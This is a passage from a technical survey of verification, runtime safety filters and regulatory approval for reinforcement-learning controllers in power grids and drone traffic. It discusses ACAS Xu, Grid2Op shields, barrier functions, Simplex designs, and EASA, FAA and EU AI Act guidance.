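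The researchers did complete a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. Those speeds are around or above the speed of sound. Delivery drones fly at roughly 100 to 150 feet per second, the range where random simulation found most of the unsafe cases. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, although a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The networks were an early research prototype, so the results don't show that the version of ACAS Xu now in flight trials is unsafe.

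Bak and Tran also measured how well random testing would have done. Engineers had tested the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters. In new batches of that size with random starting positions, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch when both aircraft stayed at the same height. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would have contained none. The rule of three still holds, since a batch with no near-collisions shows a rate below one in 500,000 and the true rate under these conditions was about one in 21 million. But dangerous flights did exist, and the proof-based method found them quickly.

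The proof also has a weak point, because it depends on the accuracy of the model $F$. If a real drone turns more slowly than the model predicts, a flight that Bak and Tran's method marks as safe may end in a collision. Single decisions are easier to check, largely because a verifier doesn't need $F$ to check them.

### Verified networks for power systems

Power researchers have verified neural networks that imitate dispatch software. These networks are trained with supervised or self-supervised learning, not RL, and have been used only in research calculations on test grids. They take the demand at every point of the grid and predict the cheapest safe generator settings, up to thousands of times faster than a conventional solver. Their errors are small on average, but *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, a 2025 paper, cites several studies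 in which the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the average.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, report the first complete check of all operating limits for large networks of this type, on grids with up to 793 buses. Each load could take any value between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. They trained one set of networks in the standard way and another with an extra penalty based on a calculated limit for the worst possible violation. The table gives the largest voltage violation as a fraction of nominal voltage:

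| Grid | Standard training: worst of 5,000 tests | Standard training: proven limit | Extra penalty: worst of 5,000 tests | Extra penalty: proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The extra penalty let the researchers prove much stronger results, including that the predicted line flows on the 57-bus grid never exceed their limits. But "verified" here means only that they calculated an upper bound on the violation, which may be above zero. With a bound of 0.35, a voltage could still be outside the permitted band by 35% of nominal, which no TSO could accept. The real worst case lies somewhere between the test result and the proven bound, and it may be much milder than the bound because the verifier ran out of time and its approximations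 are loose.

The proof also applies only to the grid state that the neural network predicts. On the 793-bus grid, the predicted voltages matched the demand at individual loads only to about 85% on average, so the real flows would differ from the verified ones. The calculation assumes one fixed layout with all equipment working. A topology action would change the equations and require a new proof, and N-1 security would require a separate proof for the loss of each component.

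*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) covered grids of up to 1,354 buses, compared with about 21,000 in the full model of the New England grid mentioned earlier. It used a simplified model that ignores voltage and reactive power. It also checked a property less relevant to safety, which was how much more the neural network's dispatch could cost than the best one.

### Verifying RL policies

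A verifier can check a trained RL policy in the same way, because the check doesn't depend on how the network got its weights. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that tools for verifying single decisions are the most mature. For whole sequences of decisions, there is no standard benchmark, and scale is the main obstacle. The survey's own comparison covers collision-avoidance networks and small simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but no policies for power grids or drone traffic.

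Some newer methods map the region of inputs where a policy chooses badly, so engineers can see where to retrain it or hand over control. On a vertical collision-avoidance network, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The faster method is very useful for debugging, but the roughly 10% it missed could still contain the state that causes an accident.

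Grid policies would be much harder to verify than ACAS Xu. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, whereas the 118-substation benchmark gives a policy 4,460. Policies with memory are harder still, because the verifier has to consider every history that could have led to the current decision. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses such policies with a method whose results hold with high probability rather than certainty.

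When several policies share a system, a verifier can check each one separately, but Marzari and colleagues list as an open question when such checks are enough to show that the policies are safe together. Separate checks wouldn't be enough on the simulated 118-substation grid, where zones overloaded each other's lines. Marzari and colleagues also list rare events and differences between the model and the real system as unsolved problems, and both limit testing too. Checking a single proposed action just before it takes effect is a much smaller task, because the checker only has to consider the present state of the grid or airspace.

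## Can a safety filter make a learned controller safe?

A safety filter is a separate component that checks every action a controller proposes and changes or replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. If the filter works, safety depends on a smaller component that engineers can read, test and perhaps verify, and they don't have to prove anything about the neural network. Unless stated otherwise, the systems below ran in closed loop only in simulation.

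### Blocking an action or trimming it

A shield blocks unsafe actions outright. It may use a list of forbidden actions, like the mask in the German switching prototype described earlier, or simulate each proposed action and reject any that would overload a line. Blocking suits switching, since a line is either open or closed. Some researchers build the limits into training instead. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, for example, turns voltage and line limits into costs that an RL policy learns to avoid, which discourages violations but can't prevent them.

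When the action is an amount, the filter can trim it. Projection replaces the proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$ with the nearest action that satisfies every limit:

$$\min_u \ \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Au \le b$$

Each row of $Au \le b$ is one limit, and a proposal that already satisfies them all passes unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy requests 30 MW from a battery. A nearby line carries 95 MW and has a limit of 100 MW, and each megawatt from the battery adds 0.4 MW to the line. The full request would raise the line's load to 107 MW. To stay within the limit, the battery's output $u$ must satisfy $95 + 0.4u \le 100$, so the filter allows only $5/0.4 = 12.5$ MW.

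But the 0.4 is an estimate. If the true figure is 0.5, the line reaches $95 + 0.5 \times 12.5 = 101.25$ MW, and the filter has allowed an overload. Engineers can guard against this by using the highest plausible figure. With 0.5 in the formula, the filter allows only 10 MW, which is safe in both cases but leaves 2.5 MW of usable battery power unused if 0.4 is correct.

### Braking early enough

A drone can't stop instantly, so a filter that reacts only at the minimum distance reacts too late. A control barrier function limits how fast the drone may use up its safety margin. Let $h$ be the margin, for example the distance between two drones minus the required separation. The condition at each step is

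$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\beta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Suppose two drones must stay at least 100 m apart and are now 150 m apart, and $\beta = 0.2$ per second. The margin is 50 m and may shrink to 40 m in the next second, so the drones may approach each other at up to 10 m/s. When the margin is 10 m, they may approach at only 2 m/s. Each step keeps at least 80% of the margin, so the margin never becomes negative.

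This works only if the drones can slow down as fast as the condition requires. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, therefore uses a version that includes acceleration:

$$\ddot{h} + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot{h} + \alpha_1\alpha_2\,h \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, $\ddot h$ is the rate at which $\dot h$ changes, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are positive numbers that set how early the drone brakes. The filter replaces the proposed acceleration with the nearest one that satisfies this condition. In simulated flights among fixed obstacles, a drone with a conventional controller flew through the protected zones without the filter and stayed just outside them with it.

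### Stable policies and backup controllers

Engineers can also restrict which policies training can produce. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) does this for grid frequency. Each generator's response is a function $u = f(s)$ of an internal signal $s$, which the controller updates from the frequency error and the power balance. RL can give $f$ almost any shape, as long as it passes through zero and always increases, so that a larger signal produces a larger response. Yu and colleagues prove that the frequency then returns to nominal after a sudden imbalance, at the lowest generation cost.

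The proof assumes that the grid behaves linearly, which becomes less accurate in a large disturbance. It also covers only where the frequency settles. Customers lose power if the frequency drops too far before then, and training reduces that drop but doesn't guarantee a limit on it.

The Simplex design switches between two controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a main controller that nobody has fully verified, a trusted backup, a monitor that watches for danger, and a switch. In Auto GCAS, which stops military aircraft from flying into the ground, the main controller is the pilot and the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

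The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe. A drone flying at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, the drone covers another 20 m between checks, so the backup has to take over at least 70 m from an obstacle.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derived such switching conditions automatically for a small local grid whose main controller was an RL policy. They first used a barrier function to prove the backup controller safe. On a real-time power system simulator, the design kept the grid safe even when they attacked the neural network.

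In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently after a switch, so one brief alarm ends any benefit from the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back and retrain the network. Retraining is less of a problem here than it is for testing, because the proof covers the backup and the switch, so it stays valid when the network changes. Some useful backup controllers are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation, and used the method to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft.

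### A shield for the grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) studies a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. A PPO policy trained on a 14-substation grid could either do nothing or disconnect one line. The shield simulated the next step and vetoed any action that would leave a line with a loading above 0.98. According to the main text, the shield then searched for a similar safe action, but according to the appendix, it took no action on the grid.

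The study compares an ordinary ("flat") policy with a hierarchical one, which chooses a switching goal that a lower layer carries out. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, normal | Flat policy | 164 | 0.92 | none (no shield) |
| | Flat policy and shield | 188 | 0.89 | not reported |
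| 14 substations, line outage | Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | none (no shield) |
| | Flat policy and shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical policy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid (59 lines), not seen in training | Flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | none (no shield) |
| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical policy | 200 | 0.98 | none (no shield) |
| | Hierarchical policy and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

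The shield tripled the flat policy's survival after an outage, but the loading still peaked at 1.14 on average, well above the limit that the shield was supposed to enforce. An outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and the veto rule can then block an action that would reduce the overload. Suppose a line is at 1.2 and a switching action would bring it down to 1.05. The shield vetoes the action because 1.05 is still above 0.98, which leaves the line at 1.2. Comparing each action with doing nothing would avoid this.

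The hierarchical policy did best after an outage, and the shield vetoed only one of its actions in every four runs. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from the policy, though the study doesn't report how the policy did in this test without the shield.

The study presents transfer to unseen grids as a major result, but its large-grid test was too easy to show that the shield was necessary, because the flat policy without a shield also survived all 200 steps. The best sign that the shield helped is the drop in the hierarchical policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87. On another unseen grid, the full design survived 190 steps on average. The study describes the shield-only baseline as a trained policy in one place and as random choices in another, and it doesn't explain how a network built for the small grid's lines can choose among the large grid's. The shield also didn't enforce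 N-1 security, because it never checked whether the grid could withstand the loss of another component.

### A filter for drones

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested an RL policy in simulated delivery traffic with about 65 drones per run. The policy had trained with accurate positions and could slow a drone down, hold its speed or speed it up. In the tests, the researchers shifted the reported positions by up to 60 m in whatever direction best hid the danger.

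Researchers compared two filters. Both began by calculating the most dangerous situation consistent with the reported data. With the setting that worked best, this shifted each drone's assumed position up to 42 m closer to the other along each axis. The action filter then checked the policy's chosen action against a barrier condition and replaced the action if it failed. The observation filter gave the worst-case positions to the policy and did not change the action it chose.

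The action filter made no measurable difference. The observation filter cut near-collisions, in which drones came within 100 m of each other, from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. But when the original positions were accurate, it raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 because the policy reacted to dangers that weren't there.

At least one action satisfied the barrier condition almost every time, so a lack of safe options doesn't explain the action filter's failure. Zongo and Wei attribute it to the condition covering only the next second, while the policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer period. Replacing one action can spoil the whole sequence. With the most pessimistic setting and small position errors, the filter overrode nearly every decision and still didn't improve safety.

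Barrier functions could still be useful for drones. The researchers wrote this one by hand and added it after training, and its corrections were crude because there were only three possible actions. Zongo and Wei also point out that an action filter can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. With an observation filter, the neural network still chooses the response, so no such guarantee is possible.

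### When the guarantee holds

A filter can promise safety only if the system starts in a set of states $S$ that contains no unsafe state and that the filter can always stay inside. If $F$ is the filter's model of how the system moves and $w$ is a disturbance, the requirement is

$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is an available action } a \text{ with } F(s,a,w) \in S \text{ for every allowed } w$$

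The model must also be accurate, and the filter must find such an action before the next step. The grid shield above checked only the next step's loadings and never calculated a set like $S$. A grid can be within its limits now but have no available action that will keep it within them five minutes later.

**Is the model right?** In the battery example it wasn't, and the filter had no way to notice. Real filters use the same kind of estimate. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, built one for a simulated 140-bus grid, where a policy adjusts 48 generators to control frequency. The policy learned from a conventional controller's simulated records, which the paper calls offline RL, although it involves no trial and error. The filter estimates the new line flows $f'$ from

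$$f' \approx f + H\,\Delta p$$

where $f$ is the present flows, $\Delta p$ is the change in generation and $H$ holds the sensitivities, like the 0.4 in the example. It then predicts the frequency over the next second with a model that treats all the generators as a single machine. If either check fails, conventional AGC takes over. As Shamseldein acknowledges, the single-machine model can't detect one region's generators swinging against another's, so an action could pass both checks and make such a swing worse.

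Rahmadiansah tested whether the filter could still find a safe action when the drone's acceleration was limited. At 0.75 m/s² the filter still worked. At 0.5 m/s² it found no acceptable action at 352 time steps and fell back on the original controller's command, reduced to the acceleration limit. The simulated drone came within about 0.3 m of an obstacle's centre, so it flew through the obstacle. It also followed its planned route more closely than any of the drones that avoided the obstacles, so a test that measured only tracking accuracy would have ranked this run best.

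Limits can also conflict. If a second line in the battery example needs at least 15 MW from the battery to stay within its limit, no battery setting keeps both lines within their limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that a filter that must meet several safety requirements within equipment limits may have a solution in only some states.

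The two fields differ most in what happens when the filter rejects every action. When a power line is overloaded, doing nothing is often unsafe because the line will soon trip. The fallback has to be an active measure, such as redispatch or disconnecting some customers, and someone has to prepare it in advance. A drone with rotors sometimes has a much simpler fallback, which is to hover or land. But hovering in a busy corridor puts a drone in the way of others, landing needs clear ground, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover. The drones in Zongo and Wei's simulation couldn't hover because their minimum speed was 7.5 m/s.

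A safety filter can also leave a system stuck. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) examines how barrier filters create deadlocks, in which the filter counteracts the controller's push towards its goal and the system comes to rest. A drone stuck in front of a building has avoided a collision, but it is still using up its battery.

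**Does the filter find the action in time?** A joint filter has to keep every pair of drones apart, and the number of pairs grows from 3 among three drones to 190 among twenty. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that the calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three drones and 16.9 for twenty, out of 50 milliseconds available per decision. This is fast enough, but the figures exclude the time to collect every drone's position and proposed action by radio. Grid filters have more time for each decision, especially for switching, but they may have far more to calculate.

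**Do several filters work together?** Suppose two batteries affect the line in the example, and each has its own filter. Each filter correctly calculates that the line has room for 5 MW and allows its battery 12.5 MW. Together, the batteries bring the line to 105 MW. The filters need to share the remaining capacity or let one component decide for both.

*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) measures how much the rule for sharing avoidance between vehicles matters. The paper simulates groups of 6 to 12 vehicles on crossing paths, steered by a conventional controller with no RL. When each pair split the duty to keep apart equally, at least one vehicle had no acceptable action in about half of the time steps, and vehicles came too close in 118 of 160 runs. A vehicle surrounded by several others can't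 do half of the avoiding for all of them. When a central program instead gave more of the duty to vehicles with room to move, the share of steps without an acceptable action fell to 6.2% and the number of unsafe runs fell to 24.

That is a big improvement, but 15% of runs in deliberately crowded conditions were still unsafe. The method also needs a central program that has every drone's position, which competing companies might not want to share.

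### What the learned part still adds

A filter that can simulate every possible action could also pick the best one, which may leave little for a policy to do. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, compared an RL method with exhaustive simulation in Grid2Op. In their design, a neural network trained on simulator results predicts which actions are least likely to cause an overload, and an RL policy chooses from that shortlist. The non-learned alternative simulates every action one step ahead and takes the best.

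On the 14-substation grid, the learned design and the exhaustive method both kept the grid running for the full week. On the 36-substation grid, with almost 67,000 actions, the learned design earned 94.6% of the exhaustive method's reward and was about 200 times faster. The extra speed was unnecessary in this test because the exhaustive method averaged only 184 milliseconds per step, and each interval lasted five minutes.

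Computing time could matter once the filter also checks N-1 security. If one power-flow calculation takes 20 milliseconds (an invented figure), checking one action against the loss of each of 186 lines takes nearly 4 seconds. At that rate, checking all of the roughly 73,000 actions on the 118-substation grid would take about three days, while checking the best 50 would take three minutes. A policy that reliably finds those 50 would be very useful, even if a simulation makes the final choice. Dogoulis and Cordy's results suggest that this is still difficult on large grids. Their design kept the 118-substation grid running for 435 steps on average, compared with 113 for PPO alone and 718 for a specialised program adapted from a competition winner.

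The learned policy is easier to justify where a good decision depends on what happens over many steps. In Zongo and Wei's simulation, the policy's manoeuvres provided the safety that the barrier condition didn't. Shamseldein reports that the generator policy, with its filter, reduced the accumulated area control error by more than 99% compared with tuned AGC. A gain that large, from a policy trained on a conventional controller's records, needs an independent test. The share of proposals that the filter approved also depended on the policy. Early versions proposed jumps of a gigawatt or more, and the filter approved nearly all proposals only after Shamseldein had the policy propose changes in output instead of new output levels.

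A filter used during training can make the policy itself more dangerous. In the battery example, the filter reduces requests for 30 MW and 300 MW to 12.5 MW. Both earn the same reward, so the policy never learns that 300 MW is worse. Gadipudi and colleagues used SAC to train three simulated drones with a barrier filter. With the filter switched off, the drones collided in 98% of runs. If a filter failed or ran out of time during operation, the actions of a policy like this would go unchecked.

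To address this, the researchers trained the policy on the actions that the filter had allowed, and trained it to imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions, which rarely arise in filtered training. Policies trained this way, using only what each drone could sense nearby, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs without a filter. By the rule of three, that supports a collision rate below about one in 600 runs under those conditions. In 17 of 18 laboratory flights with three or five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact, although an external camera system supplied the positions. When a policy trained with three drones controlled twenty, collisions occurred in 3.3% of simulated runs with random routes.

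## What must a controller show to be approved?

An aviation regulator must accept the safety evidence for a new flight computer before a certified aircraft can carry it. Nobody issues a similar approval for grid control room software, so the TSO decides what is safe enough to use. As of late 2026, neither sector has a finished, accepted method for approving an RL controller, although Europe's aviation regulator has proposed guidance that includes RL.

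### Why a trained network fits aviation's software rules badly

Aviation software assurance depends on tracing code back to requirements. Engineers start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and finally write the code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they are expected to show which requirement each part of the code meets. For example, if a drone must slow down when another drone comes within 100 m, a reviewer can read the line of code that compares the distance with 100 and check that tests cover both sides of the limit.

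A trained network has no such line. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that because training sets the network's weights, the designer can't derive requirements that describe them or show that they satisfy the higher-level requirement. The network's behavior at 100 m depends on thousands of weights, none of which means anything on its own.

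Structural coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Testers of ordinary software use it because untested code may hide a fault. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

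Regulators are therefore developing "learning assurance", which relies on evidence about how a network was trained rather than about its code. The developer must state the conditions the network is meant for, show that the training data cover them, and estimate how well the network will perform on inputs it has never seen. The developer must also show that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's hardware as it did on the training computers.

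Learning assurance suits supervised learning better than RL. A supervised network learns from a dataset that exists before training starts, so an assessor can check that dataset for wrong labels and missing conditions. An RL program generates its own data during training. The situations it practises in depend on the simulator, the reward and its current policy, and a small change to the reward can change those situations. The assessor therefore has to judge the process that generates the data, and the methods for doing that are much less mature.

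Although the FAA's roadmap describes ACAS X as a product of machine learning, the system is a weak precedent for RL because engineers can check any entry in its table against the model and penalties they wrote down.

### What the aviation documents cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a concept paper on AI that gives applicants early guidance, and it has formally proposed rules in NPA 2025-07. The FAA has an AI roadmap. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

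| Document | State in late 2026 | Covers RL? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published | Mentions it, but gives no full guidance | No |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Yes | No |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, published in November 2025 | No, left for later | Not yet |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No specific method | No |
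| ARP6983/ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | No | Only if a regulator adopts it as a way to comply |

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with one, and Level 3 systems use advanced automation, with the person far away or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an unsigned blog post on the concept paper, adds that a Level 2 system may carry out actions while a person keeps full power to override it.

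The same RL policy could fall into any of these levels. It would be at Level 1 if it suggested a turn to a drone's pilot, Level 2 if it made the turn while the pilot watched, and Level 3 if nobody watched the individual flight. Tactical deconfliction for large delivery fleets needs Level 3, because no human controller keeps the drones apart. Issue 2 of the concept paper stops at Level 2. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment, is the first to add both RL and Level 3, so the guidance most relevant to a Level 3 RL controller is still a proposal.

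*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two ideas that would matter for reinforcement learning. First, a precise description of the operating conditions would substitute for the missing link between requirements and code. Second, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for scrutiny one level lower, but never where a failure would be catastrophic.

NPA 2025-07 is closer to becoming law. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. According to EASA, the plan for this rulemaking lists the U-space regulation among the rules concerned, so the result could apply to drone traffic services as well as aircraft.

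The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is narrower still. Its first issue will cover only supervised learning and leave out information security and human factors, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists publication for the end of that year and a report on the standard's gaps for RL for June 2027. The report will only identify those gaps, so a usable standard for RL is probably years away.

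These documents also limit how much harm a learned component could cause. Aviation grades components by the worst result of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). The draft standard goes no higher than level C, and EASA will at first accept machine learning only below level B. These limits might still allow a small drone's controller, because the FAA writes that level D may be appropriate for systems on small drones whose failure could lead to loss of control. For such a drone, the obstacle would be the training method, not the severity of a crash. A controller that could steer a drone into an airliner might well need a stricter level.

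The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. In one project, Collins developed a small neural network that advises pilots on the best cruising altitude, replacing a slower algorithm. The network rates as level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed in an "issue paper" on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't describe any use of RL in the project. It is good evidence that a learned component can get through the American approval process, but an altitude adviser is about the easiest kind to approve.

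### Learning in service

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A frozen RL policy counts as learned. Its developer may collect data in service, retrain the policy and release a new version, but each version needs its own safety assurance. With learning AI, nobody can assess every version, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. In 2024 the FAA called this a lower priority and expected it to remain in early research for more than three years. The draft joint standard excludes systems that adapt in service, and EASA's first approvals are for models trained beforehand.

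The EU AI Act is more permissive, allowing a high-risk system to keep learning in service without a new assessment if its provider specified the changes as part of the original one. That could work for a controller that adjusts one number within a fixed range, but it is hard to see how a provider could specify in advance the changes retraining will make to every weight in a network.

### Who approves control-room software?

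Electricity law regulates the outcome and leaves the choice of software to the TSO. The European rule on N-1 security applies equally whether a switching plan comes from an engineer, an optimisation program or an RL policy, and the TSO is responsible if the plan fails.

North American standards also cover staff training. NERC's PER-005 requires the organisations that run the grid to list every real-time task that affects reliability and train their staff to perform it, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). An RL assistant would change how staff carry out some of those tasks, so its owner would probably have to revise the training, but the standard includes no test of the assistant itself.

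Control room staff are often the hardest approvers to satisfy. Cassiadoro and colleagues, who have long experience of introducing new tools in control rooms, report that staff expect a tool to solve a real problem accurately and unambiguously, and to present a clear message. Its owner must be able to keep it available around the clock, and staff must be able to take manual control when it fails. These conditions are sensible but set no numerical thresholds, so two TSOs could apply them to the same policy and reach opposite decisions.

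The EU AI Act adds binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. This classification does not depend on the training method, so it can cover RL. Providers must document these systems, assess them against the Act's requirements and monitor them in use. These duties take effect later than other parts of the Act.

It isn't obvious which grid controllers count as safety components. The Act's preamble describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A policy that relieves dangerous overloads might qualify, while one that only reduces the cost of redispatch might not. Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider the Act's framework too general for critical systems without further specialisation. In their design for an AI assistant, a regulatory officer checks final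 decisions against agreed measures of trustworthiness.

New York's Public Service Commission is starting by finding out what AI utilities already use. On 17 September 2026, it gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The order defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. This clearly includes RL, and probably a good deal of ordinary forecasting and optimisation software.

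The order binds the utilities, but it only requires an inventory. It doesn't approve or forbid any controller, including one that learns in service. The examples in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* are customer service, equipment inspection, outage prediction and grid connections for large customers, and none involves software that switches lines. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for AI governance, which could lead to firmer requirements.

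### An assurance case for RL

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Both a regulator and a TSO could use one. At the University of York, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a way to build such cases for machine learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to RL. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

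1. Describe the system and its operating conditions, and decide which safety requirements the RL component has to meet.
2. Translate these into requirements that developers can train and test against.
3. Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.
4. Train the policy, record every design choice, including the reward, and run the internal tests.
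5. Let the separate team carry out its verification plan.
6. Install the policy in the full system, test it again, and log the sequence of events before each error.

If any stage fails, the work returns to an earlier one. The third stage differs most from the original method, which would produce datasets here. Imrie and colleagues instead apply the usual tests of data quality to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator should match the equipment in service, reproduce its physics accurately and cover all operating conditions, and the training plan should give the program enough practice in each condition.

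The method was tested on a simulated delivery vehicle, which an RL policy steered in closed loop. The vehicle had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, stay out of unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 runs) | Separate team, random starts (500 runs) | Separate team, starts near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
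| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collides in no more than 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The developers' results met all three targets, but when the separate team started the vehicle 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle, it missed two of the targets. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the third stage. This is a good argument for hiding the verification plan from developers, who could otherwise train the controller for those tests.

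The example is less convincing as evidence that the vehicle met its requirements in ordinary conditions. With 1,000 runs, chance alone can move the success rate by about three percentage points, so 60.2% doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The 57.6% could also have fallen below 60% by chance. The limit on unsafe zones is supposed to hold on every mission, but the test results give only an average, and with an average of 15.9, some missions could easily have exceeded 20.

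The printed formulas also contain slips that an assessor would have to resolve. The reward is

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal, $\beta$ is a scaling factor and $c_t$ is the cost of unsafe behaviour. The paper sets $c_t$ to −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number gives the vehicle a bonus of 10 for hitting the obstacle. The formulas for the mathematical check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and colliding. The low collision rate suggests that these are misprints and that the software was right. But an assurance case is only useful if its documents describe the system that developers actually built.

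The largest simplification in the work by Imrie and colleagues is that the simulator matches reality perfectly, because the vehicle exists only in simulation. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. For a grid or a drone fleet, the hardest part of the argument is showing that the simulator matches reality.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on Britain's Project Bluebird, considers what it would take to move from simulation to live traffic. The project trained a PPO policy to recommend turns and height changes for airliners. In the hypothetical live trial, the policy would stay fixed and a human controller would approve every instruction. The policy has run only in simulation, and Britain has no established route to certify it.

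The project has adapted the training course for human controllers into an exam for software, with qualified assessors as examiners. The case study is inconsistent about whether the RL policy has passed. One passage implies that it has, but another mentions only rule-based and optimisation programs as having taken the exam. Such an exam is useful because it tests whole sequences of decisions against a standard the industry already trusts. It would be less useful for drones, because drone traffic has no human controllers whose standard could be applied to the software.

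### Two controllers on the way to approval

Suppose a delivery company wants an RL policy to change its drones' speed and heading in flight, and a TSO wants one to carry out topology actions in a region. Both policies would be frozen, and no one would approve individual actions.

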